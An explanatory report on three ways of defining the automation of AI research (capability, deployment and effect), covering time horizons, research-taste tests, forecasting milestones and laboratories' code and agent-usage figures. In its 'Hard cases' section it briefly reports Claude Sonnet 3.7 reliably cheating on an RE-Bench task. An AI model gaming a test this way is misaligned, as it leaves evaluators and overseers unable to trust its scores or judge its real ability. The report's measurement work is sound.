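# Capability, deployment and effect: three ways to define the automation of AI research

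## What research automation means and the three kinds of milestone

AI research is all the work, including engineering, that goes into improving artificial intelligence systems: choosing questions, designing and running experiments, writing code and analysing results. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of this work using ordinary software. The leading AI laboratories now give a growing share of it to their own AI systems, and some want to automate much more. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI repeated its aim of having an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

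"The automation of AI research" can mean that an AI system is able to do the researchers' work, that laboratories have handed the work over to AI, or that AI has sped up progress. These events can happen months or years apart, so two well-informed people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether automation has happened.

### The work and what goes into it

A present-day AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers. In training, a program sets these numbers by repeatedly running the model on examples, measuring the errors and adjusting the numbers a little. Much of AI research is a search for ways to make this process produce better models.

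Suppose a researcher thinks removing repetitive web pages from the training data would help. Someone writes code to filter the pages, trains one small model with the filter and one without, and compares them. If the filter helps, the team tests it again on a larger model, because many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale. Ideas that still help go into the big training run that produces a model for release. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) describes a typical month at a laboratory in much this way, with many teams running experiments like these at the same time on a shared stock of chips.

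There are several ways to divide up AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, divides it by the two main job titles. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write code, monitor experiments, fix bugs and build datasets. The jobs overlap in practice, but the division is useful because AI systems have so far helped most with the engineering.

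Counting automated tasks requires a finer list, and the standard one fits AI research poorly. O\*NET, the American database of occupations that economists use to study automation, has an entry for computer research scientists. Its first task is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, points out that this is too vague to help. Joe Kwon, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho have since drawn up a list of more than 60 tasks in frontier AI research, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced in June. OpenAI uses the list to sort what its researchers ask of AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps on their own) into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Use of the agents grew in every phase between January and August 2026, though high-level planning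 remained a minimal fraction of what they wrote.

With a list like this, one can state a task share, which is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do or does do, usually weighted by working time. The share AI can do differs from the share it actually does, so a figure such as "60% of tasks" is hard to interpret without knowing which one it refers to.

Besides people and code, research uses computing power (compute). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates three uses of compute. Training compute produces models, experimental compute runs trials, and inference compute runs existing models, including the agents that write research code. The paper treats data as a further input.

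*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that 9.6% of it went to the final training of released models. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that were never released. The sample is only three companies, and the figures measure dollars rather than calculations performed. Still, they show why faster coding alone need not speed up research equally, because a laboratory that automated its coding would still have to wait for its experiments to run.

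### Effective compute

A laboratory can get a better model by using more training compute or by using the same amount more efficiently. Improvements in methods that reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance are called algorithmic progress. Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress", because better training data may account for much of the gain. Its newsletter's best guess is that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold each year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. This uncertainty about the normal rate of progress makes it hard to show that progress has sped up.

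Effective compute combines the two routes in one number. It is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. Say a laboratory trains a model today with ten times the compute it used two years ago, and its methods now need only a third as much compute for the same result:

10 (compute) × 3 (efficiency) = 30 (effective compute)

The new model should perform about as well as one trained with the old methods and thirty times the old compute. Nobody trains that second model, so the factor of thirty is an estimate. METR (2025), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, makes this comparison explicit in its own definition, which is based on how much more compute a team would have needed to match the later model using algorithms from the time of the earlier model, given about three months to adapt them to the larger scale.

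Some improvements raise efficiency more in large training runs than in small ones. Epoch AI cites an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a very small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. A measured efficiency gain therefore applies to a particular scale, and a laboratory that only buys more chips can appear to have found better algorithms.

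### Capability, deployment and effect

Under a capability definition, a milestone is reached when a system *could* do a stated part of researchers' work, whether or not anyone uses it for that. To claim that the milestone has been reached is to claim that, given these tasks, these tools and this budget, the system would do the work to this standard. Cunningham and colleagues define "R&D automatability" along these lines, as AI being able to autonomously make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at equal cost. A system that matched a good researcher at a hundred times the price would therefore not qualify. They add that automatability does not imply automation, since people might keep their research jobs because new technology spreads slowly or because regulation requires it.

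Under a deployment definition, the milestone is reached when laboratories actually give AI a stated part of the research work. The evidence is in their records of who or what wrote the code, who approved the experiment and how researchers spent the week. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses "automation" in this sense, to mean the use of AI to carry out parts of the research process, anywhere from suggesting hypotheses to running the whole process. It treats good test scores only as a leading indicator that such use may follow.

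An effect definition sets a milestone that is met when AI makes progress faster, by a stated factor, than it would have been without AI. This is the hardest kind to check because it compares the actual world with one in which AI did not help, which no one can observe. Toner and colleagues include an effect in their definition of automated AI research, which is any use of AI that accelerates progress in the field. If every engineer used a tool all day but the pace of progress stayed the same, the tool would count as automation under Chan and colleagues' definition but not under Toner and colleagues'.

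Discussions of effect often use two quantities, uplift and the progress multiplier. Uplift is the factor by which AI increases what a researcher or engineer gets done in a given time. The progress multiplier is the pace of progress with AI help divided by the pace without it.

Uplift depends on which work one counts. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four code changes, at an hour each. AI halves the time for a code change. The same work now takes six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33. But the engineer still works eight hours and now finishes four documents and eight code changes, which would have taken twelve hours without AI, an uplift of 1.5. Under some simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between these two figures.

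A large uplift can occur with a modest progress multiplier. *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, in which the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's model Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Yet in its published safety documentation for Mythos, the company put the overall gain to its research and development "well short of" twofold. METR (2026) considers that statement compatible with individual researchers being more than twice as productive.

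Progress multipliers should also specify which kind of progress they measure. Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier covers only algorithmic progress, so a multiplier of five means that one week with AI yields as much algorithmic progress as five weeks without it. Overall progress also depends on the supply of chips, which AI coders do little to increase in the short run. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* roughly estimates that a threefold speed-up of research labour might make overall AI progress only about 1.6 times as fast.

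### One laboratory, three dates

In January, a hypothetical laboratory's newest model passes every engineering test the laboratory can devise. It writes experiment code, finds bugs and fixes failing training runs as well as the staff engineers do, at no greater cost. Nothing else changes that month. Engineers still do the work, with the model as an assistant, and a person approves each change.

In September the managers give the model authority over engineering, so it can change the code and launch experiments within a fixed budget without asking anyone. Scientists still choose the questions and judge the answers.

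The following June, the laboratory's analysts find that progress is 1.5 times as fast as before. For example, if the efficiency of its algorithms used to triple every twelve months, it would now triple every eight.

That last finding is an observed acceleration, which is the present pace divided by an earlier one, whatever the cause. New chips or staff could have produced some of it. The part caused by AI is the attributable acceleration, and only that part counts towards an effect milestone. This example assumes that the laboratory added no chips or staff and would have continued at its old pace without AI, so AI accounts for the whole factor of 1.5.

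The date when research was automated at this laboratory depends on the definition. It is January if judged by what the model could do, September if judged by who does the engineering, and the following June if judged by whether AI has raised the pace by half. If two colleagues had bet the year before on whether AI would "automate engineering" by 31 December, the bet would be won under the first two definitions and lost under the third. They would have to settle the dispute by going back to the wording of the bet, since inspecting the laboratory further could not resolve it.

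All three dates concern engineering only. The kind of milestone and how much of the research it covers are separate, and a claim is clear only if it includes both. A system that could do all of a laboratory's research, including choosing the questions, would also meet a capability definition, but a far more demanding one than the January model met.

A single announcement can contain all three kinds of claim, as OpenAI's statement of September 2026 did. The company made a capability claim when it reported reaching its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its deployment claim was that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. It was more guarded about effect. Many staff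 had the impression that agents were meaningfully accelerating research, but OpenAI warned that the overall pace of progress would probably not keep up with its usage figures.

### Other orders

The hypothetical laboratory reached its milestones in the order that seems natural, but an effect can come first. Assistants that handle only parts of the work may speed up research by 50% long before any system could do an engineer's whole job. Staff in Anthropic's poll reported fourfold gains when, by the company's own account, its models were still much worse than people at choosing goals.

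Deployment can also come before capability. A laboratory might give its model work that its staff do better, because the model is cheaper or because a rival has done the same. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push companies to automate as fast as they can, even when the developers dislike the consequences.

Deployment may not visibly change the pace of progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that more automation may be needed just to maintain the present rate of progress, as could happen if new ideas were becoming harder to find. Suppose the invented laboratory's pace would have fallen to two-thirds of its old level without AI, but stays the same with it. The observed acceleration is then 1, meaning no change, while the progress multiplier is 1 ÷ ⅔, or 1.5. An analyst who looked only at the laboratory's rate of progress would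 conclude that AI had made no difference.

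## Capability definitions: what a system could do

A capability definition has to specify what work a system must be able to do and what counts as being able to do it. Forecasters and testers have specified the work in four ways: as a set of tasks, a whole job, a choice a company would make, and the speed-up a company would get from using the system. Defining "able to" is harder, because a system may manage the work only with special prompting, only half the time or only at great expense. Whether such a performance counts can change the date of a milestone by months or years.

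### Single tasks

METR rates AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can finish, where length is the time a person would take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, as the time people typically need for tasks that AI models "can complete with 50% success rate". To estimate it, METR times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and has the model attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. A system with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person five hours, though the system itself may need only minutes.

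*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how fast the figure was rising in early 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were still hard enough to show where it failed. The human times were also rough, since METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January version of the test and estimated the rest. By November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

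A horizon also depends on which tasks the testers choose. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and moved to new testing software, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, although the model had not changed. Equal multiples of human time also don't add equal difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

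Most of METR's original tasks have answers that a program can check. Its November update added some that require judgement, and models did worse on these, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For example, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. However, METR rated the best recent designs "borderline above the bar", while the best from a year earlier were clearly below it.

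Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) use "research taste" to mean skill at choosing interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. Their test, *TasteVal*, gives the system a problem and assesses only the design and interpretation.

The model under test, which Jaffe and Sherburn call the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second AI agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs the experiment on a single H100 (a chip for training AI) and reports the results. The Researcher then decides what to try next. This continues until the experiments have used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. The Coder is the same model in every run, so a Researcher gains nothing from being a better programmer. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight tasks, including choosing training data and training language models, and keep them secret so that no model can have seen them. They also recruited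 24 human experts, and at least two attempted each task with the same Coder and the same budgets. The best human attempt at each task is the standard to beat.

The main result is a compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per run on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

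The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. Their final scores, relative to the experts' final scores, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The recent acceleration is therefore in how quickly models reach an expert's result, not in how good their final results are. A milestone for "superhuman taste" would need to specify whether it concerns speed or final quality.

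TasteVal also differs from real research because the Researcher can always find out how well it is doing. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts in the comparison still had the scores. Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' submissions for original ideas and found none with a major component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either, so this result is better evidence about the tasks than about how models differ from people.

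*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models pick research problems. Models chose the better of two AI safety research proposals, with experienced researchers' preferences as the answer key. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the key on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and about 50% for guessing.

### A whole job

The best-known job definition comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that appeared in April 2025. Its first big milestone is the superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, define this as a system that "can do any coding tasks that the best AGI company engineer does" and is also "much faster and cheaper". (An AGI company is one trying to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost everything people can.)

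Under the full definition, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run "30x as many agents as they have human research engineers", and on average each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 200 research engineers would need to be able to run 6,000 such agents. If there were enough coding to do, they could do 900 times as much of it as 200 copies of the company's best engineer in the same time.

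Coding here includes carrying out experiments but not thinking of them or deciding which to run first, so a superhuman coder could leave much of the research to people. Kokotajlo and Lifland cover the rest with a further milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, which "can do the job of the best human AI researcher" at the same thirtyfold speed and in the same numbers. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be such a researcher, or very close to one, because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AI.

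Lifland and Jurkovic also tried to identify what a system with top scores on RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks, would still need before it could do the coding job. It would have to handle much longer projects, codebases of hundreds of thousands of lines and several projects that depend on one another. It would have to know the company's own methods. It would also have to work from a vague description, without ready-made tests to show whether the code was right. Lifland thought this last gap would take six months to close at the 2024 pace of progress, while a group of professional forecasters estimated 18 months.

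### A choice between people and AI

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, replaced the superhuman coder with the Automated Coder, a milestone that has no thirtyfold requirements. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines an Automated Coder as a system that "can fully automate an AGI project's coding work". More precisely, such systems, dropped into a present-day company and using at most 5% of its computing power, "would be as productive on their own as only human coders with no AIs". The company would then find it hard to choose between keeping only its human coders and keeping only its AI coders.

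The group defines its Superhuman AI Researcher in a similar way but compares it with stronger researchers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, place it roughly where a company "would rather fire all their human researchers" and depend entirely on AI ones than have "a team of the best human researchers in the world with no AIs". The underlying model gives the system 1% of the company's computing power for choosing and interpreting experiments, and requires it to be an Automated Coder as well. The April 2025 forecast used the same name for a system that had to be 30 times as fast as the best researchers and 30 times as numerous, whereas the new version only has to match them. Forecasts for the two versions therefore concern different events.

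No real company faces this choice, because it can use both people and AI. Suppose that in a month a laboratory's engineers could produce 100 units of useful code without AI, AI could produce 110 without engineers, and the two together produce 300. The laboratory has an Automated Coder, because AI alone would produce more than the engineers alone, but firing the engineers would cut output from 300 units to 110. A company can therefore pass the preference test without laying anyone off, and passing it is not a good reason for layoffs.

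Such a test measures the capability of a system in a particular company, so a claim that a model has passed it ought to name the company. An actual company's preference would depend on salaries, chip prices, who is legally responsible for mistakes, and how much of its engineers' knowledge is unwritten. A change in any of these could reverse the result while the AI stayed the same. The AI Futures Project's more precise wording leaves out salaries and legal worries, because it compares output and fixes the share of computing power. But a company with twice as many chips can run twice as many agents on its 5%, so the same model could be an Automated Coder at a rich laboratory and fall short at a poorer one with as many engineers.

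### Potential effect

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed ranking AI systems by how much they could speed up the people who do AI research. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a system as accelerating research labour Y times if a company trying to build more powerful AI would gain as much from using it as from having all its staff work Y times as fast. The company may spend as much on running the AI as on salaries. The baseline is staff with access only to AI systems that were public in January 2023.

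This is still a capability definition, because the speed-up need not have happened. A "3x AI" is one that would produce the speed-up after the company had used it widely for a reasonable time, such as six months. The company is allowed to spend that time learning to work with the system, but not to train it further or find better ways of getting results out of it.

Greenblatt guessed that a 3x AI would seem about as clever as a fairly junior engineer, though much faster and better informed, and that a 10x AI would seem about as clever as a median engineer at a top AI company. A higher level is AI that outdoes top human experts at virtually all mental work, at least twice as fast and at no more than five times the cost. This level is defined separately because a multiplier on employees' speed means little once the employees are obsolete.

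This scale usefully gives credit for partial ability. A system that was excellent at coding but hopeless at choosing experiments could still be a 3x AI. But it is hard to say whose labour the system accelerates. A reader of the proposal pointed out that laboratories already used AI to generate and grade training data, in quantities that no staff could match at any realistic speed, and asked whether that made some fairly weak models 2x AIs or better. Greenblatt replied that the definition should cover only work that employees might do or would typically do, and conceded that this made it less precise.

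### What "could" takes for granted

The definitions differ in what they let the system spend and in how long they let a company adapt to it.

| Definition | What the system must match | Limit on running cost | Time to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | Experts' times on the same tasks | None stated | None |
| TasteVal multiplier | The best expert attempt at each task | 40 chip-hours of experiments; the model's own reasoning does not count | None |
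| Superhuman coder | The best engineer, at 30 times the speed | 5% of the company's compute for 30 agents per engineer | None stated |
| Automated Coder | All the company's coders, working without AI | 5% of the company's compute | None stated |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (current version) | A staff made up of top researchers, working without AI | 1% of compute, plus 5% for coding | None stated |
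| 3x or 10x AI | Staff who work 3 or 10 times as fast | The company's total salary bill | About six months |

Requiring higher reliability can considerably delay the date at which systems meet a capability definition. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a 50% horizon of 56 minutes, but Lifland and Jurkovic put its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeded four times in five, at only 15 minutes. That gap is a little under two doublings, and METR found that horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Requiring 80% reliability, which is still low for work that nobody checks, would therefore have delayed the date for the same task length by roughly eight months.

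People can also agree on a definition and disagree about what it takes to meet it. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need an 80% horizon of ten years on an extended version of METR's test, while Jurkovic thought six weeks might be enough. Their estimates differ eightyfold, or by more than six doublings. At the rate they assumed for early 2025, one doubling every four and a half months, closing that gap would take more than two years.

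Cost matters less than one might expect, because AI gets cheaper quickly. Lifland's median estimate was that it would take about seven months to go from a system that matched human engineers in cost and speed to one cheap and fast enough to be a superhuman coder. The 80% interval was one month to four years.

Better prompting and tools can make an existing model perform like a newer one. Jaffe and Sherburn built a version of their set-up in which Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking while its experiments ran. Its compute multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, about as much as 1.4 months of progress at the recent rate, and its total cost rose by 53%. The uncertainty interval for the multiplier's increase includes no increase. Still, a laboratory that spent months on such improvements would presumably find more, so a test that gives the model a standard set of tools will tend to date a milestone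 too late.

A capability definition can also be ambiguous about how long users have to adapt to a system. Under Greenblatt's definition, a system can be a 3x AI on the day it is finished, even if its users need six months to get that much out of it. Someone who measured the users' work in the first week would conclude that it was not a 3x AI. The AI Futures Project allows three months of preparation for its milestone of AI that matches top experts at nearly everything.

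A laboratory might also reorganise itself around the system. Lifland and Jurkovic expected much of the difficulty to come from vague instructions and missing tests. If managers wrote detailed specifications and automatic checks for every project, a weaker system could do the coding. But people would then be doing new work, so it is not obvious whether the coding job would have been automated or partly moved to someone else. A definition should specify which changes the laboratory may make.

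### Hard cases

Claude Opus 5.5 does well at research tasks but cannot do the job that combines them. It beat the experts on TasteVal, yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states that it "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". Both findings can hold because TasteVal supplies the problem, a reliable score and a competent programmer, and a researcher at a laboratory often has none of these. Some of the shortfall shows up even within the test. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

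The same gap appears in the length of tasks that systems can complete. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task horizons extrapolated from METR's results with those OpenAI and Google had reported for work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR did not measure these horizons directly, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But a factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at METR's doubling rate since 2023, a forecaster who treats a horizon on test tasks as a horizon on real work could be off by nearly two years.

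A second kind of system passes every test, but the laboratory will not trust it with the work. Sometimes the tests are at fault. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reliably cheated on one RE-Bench task, and METR had found no prompt that would make it attempt the task honestly, so a high score there would not have shown that it could do the work. In other cases the system has the capability but the laboratory chooses not to use it, for example because its rules or insurers require a human signature on every change. Human checks can help distinguish these cases. If the checkers often catch serious mistakes, those mistakes are evidence that the system is not reliable enough, whatever its scores.

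A system might be able to do everything, but only at a price nobody would pay. It might have a long time horizon, since METR's definition sets no limit on price. It would fail the other milestones, because each limits what the company can spend. This difference may not last long. A reader of Greenblatt's post argued that a very large budget adds less to what a system can do than the next improvement in the system, so what is possible only at a very high price today should soon be possible at a reasonable one.

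If a milestone is tied to human wages, AI can make it harder to meet by changing those wages. Greenblatt first required AI that outdid top experts to cost half as much as they did, then noticed that if it replaced enough experts, their wages would fall and the price of computing power would rise, until employers hardly cared which they used. Greenblatt relaxed the limit to five times the human cost. Another remedy in the post is to use the prices expected without automation.

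### Testing a capability that nobody uses

A sceptic can object that a capability nobody uses is impossible to verify. Anyone who says that a model could run a laboratory's engineering is predicting the result of an experiment that nobody has done. The people best placed to judge that prediction are the laboratory's own employees, and the laboratory may benefit from sounding either impressive or harmless.

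Trials partly address this objection. METR (2026) had ten business days before the release of Claude Opus 5.5 to test it on five tasks, including a competition to train a small language model quickly. Among other things, METR aimed to judge whether research at Anthropic would "now be dramatically accelerated" by the model, and it treated this separately from whether AI had already accelerated that research during the model's development. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. Greenblatt suggests that randomised trials of engineers working with and without AI could, in principle, measure how much AI speeds up engineering work.

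Such trials are better at confirming a capability than at ruling one out. A model that completes the task within budget and without cheating has shown that it can do it, but one that fails might have succeeded with better tools or a more patient tester. Ten days is also too short to test a definition that allows people six months to adapt, and five tasks cannot show how a system would handle hundreds of connected projects.

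A laboratory could go further by giving some projects to AI alone and similar ones to engineers without AI. This would come close to the Automated Coder test for one team. To learn whether the result held for the whole company, the laboratory would have to take all its engineers off this work for months. By then it would have handed the work to AI, so the evidence would come from deployment.

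## Deployment definitions: what laboratories hand over to AI

A deployment definition is easier to check than a capability definition, at least for people inside a laboratory, because laboratories keep records of who or what did the work. But laboratories can hand over work to very different degrees, and most of their published figures concern the lower degrees.

### Four grades of deployment

The lowest grade is use, in which staff consult AI while doing the work themselves. A researcher might ask a model to explain an error message. Usage logs or a staff survey can show whether this happens, and there is little doubt that it does at the leading laboratories. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that nearly everyone at OpenAI used Codex, the company's coding agent.

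In delegation, AI does whole tasks under a person's direction. For example, a researcher asks an agent for a filter that removes repetitive web pages, and the agent writes it, tests it and reports back. Establishing delegation requires knowing what the person asked for, what the agent returned and how much the person did in between. A record of an agent running for three hours is not enough, because someone may have corrected the agent every ten minutes.

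Substitution means that AI does work the laboratory would otherwise have hired or kept staff to do. Activity logs can't establish this, because it depends on what the laboratory would have done without AI. Better evidence would be a hiring plan from before the laboratory adopted AI, a list of cancelled vacancies, or a comparison of teams that adopted AI at different times.

A laboratory is dependent on AI when it could no longer work without it. The obvious test is to take the AI away for more than a few hours, since staff can wait out a short outage. A longer one would show whether they could still do the work themselves, and whether anyone understood the code well enough to try. Few laboratories would stop completely, so the definition needs a threshold. One reasonable choice is to call a laboratory dependent if, without AI, its output would fall well below its level before adoption because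 the old skills and arrangements had gone.

### What Anthropic's code figures measure

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released the coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. The company's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and because other software, not people, generated some of the remaining code.

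The share of code lines written by AI is a rough guide to how much work AI has taken over. A one-line change to a training method may take a week of experiments, while a thousand lines of routine tests may take an afternoon. Authorship also doesn't show who decided what to write. Anthropic says engineers still direct and review much of what Claude produces.

The company also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It called this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity, since the figure measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. The figure also does not measure how much faster research goes as a result.

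Even together, the two figures do not show that Claude took over the code engineers used to write. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and merges 800 now. If Claude writes 80% of them, the remaining 160 lines are more than the engineer's old total. If Claude writes 90%, the remaining 80 are fewer. In either case, most of Claude's code is in addition to what the engineer used to write. Staff accounts of their own work are better evidence of a handover. One Anthropic employee reported having written no code for about five months.

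Anthropic's session success rate comes closer to measuring delegation. A separate Claude model judges records of Claude Code sessions, and a session succeeds if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But if an engineer overlooks a bug, the record may contain no correction for the judge to notice. Anthropic also warns that the rate can swing in the short term when staff change what they ask for.

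Anthropic has also handed over part of the checking. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can merge. When the company ran the reviewer on past changes, it found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier claude.ai incidents. This makes the reviewer useful as an extra check, but it is a poor reason to drop human review, which Anthropic describes as a new bottleneck.

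### What OpenAI's usage figures measure

OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, a figure that measures running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that for every eight hours a person works, agents run for a combined 24.8 hours, including agents that other agents have launched. An agent that spends an hour on a dead end adds as much to this total as one that spends an hour finding a serious bug. A faster model that did the same work in half the time would halve the figure.

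The definition of an agent-hour matters even more when comparing companies. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour employees worked. In the research organisation alone, the ratio was 19, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. But Anthropic's ratio covers only agents that employees run directly, while OpenAI's also covers any subagents they launch. The gap between Anthropic's 19 and OpenAI's 3.1 is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic delegates more.

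OpenAI also published what its researchers' use of agents would cost an outside customer. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those rates come to $150,000 and $1.75 million. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Because use is so uneven, the average of 3.1 agent-workdays may describe few researchers. OpenAI also counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including project managers. These figures go out of date quickly, because spending was recently doubling about every month, as Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

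When OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks, the largest category in January 2026 was research and infrastructure code. By August, technical help and the monitoring of training runs had also grown notably. OpenAI measured the size of each category in tokens, the small chunks of text a model produces. Tokens are a poor measure of decisions, because an agent might write 100,000 of them to build a tool and 20 to recommend cancelling a project. The tiny share for high-level planning is therefore weak evidence that people still set the direction of research.

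The intervention figures are the best published evidence on delegation. OpenAI had an AI classifier estimate how long each task would take a person, whether the agent succeeded and whether someone had to step in. Over roughly the first half of 2026, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Agents completed 35% of tasks of that length without intervention in October, up from 13% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The share for tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%.

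The rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A laboratory could therefore have delegated almost all of one kind of work while using AI only as an assistant in another. In its September analysis, OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. Those tasks were probably mostly exploratory, so the success rates mainly cover less exploratory research.

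Anthropic has published a bolder figure, which Campbell (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The 26 percent is far below Claude's share of merged code, as one would expect if leading a piece of work takes more than writing its code. Such a figure depends almost entirely on what counts as leading.

### Metrics that go beyond code

Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking automation, its effect on progress, and human oversight of the research. Several would provide evidence about substitution or dependence, which code counts and agent-hours cannot establish.

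One of them is the capital share, the percentage of research spending that goes on compute:

capital share = compute costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

Total spending includes salaries and other costs. If a laboratory spends $600 million on research compute and $400 million on everything else, its capital share is 60%. If it doubles its compute spending the next year and keeps the rest constant, the share rises to 75%. The laboratory could have met a growing workload with agents instead of new staff, but it could equally have paid for a larger training run or more expensive chips.

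To tell these apart, Chan and colleagues suggest that the laboratory also report how it divides its compute. If the extra $600 million went on running agents for the company's own staff, that would suggest automation. Comparing this internal use with the compute that serves customers helps distinguish automation from ordinary growth. The two metrics alone would still not establish substitution, because the laboratory might never have planned to hire more people.

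How researchers spend their time would show how their work has changed. Chan and colleagues propose software that classifies what is on a researcher's screen, distinguishing activities such as writing code and analysing results from directing AI and reviewing its output. A large shift towards directing and reviewing would be strong evidence of automation. The software would not record thinking done away from the computer, and time may not reflect effort, since an hour of checking unfamiliar code may be more tiring than an hour of writing it.

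Anthropic has published similar figures. It found, by analysing chat summaries, that its employees spent 22% of their time managing agents, more than double the share a year earlier (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt*, 2026). Waiting for a person accounted for 80% of the delays in Claude sessions, and the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year before (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, 2026). Agent-hours alone would not show that the agents were so often waiting for someone. In November 2026 OpenAI also began to report how its researchers spend their time and how its agent use compares with its labour costs.

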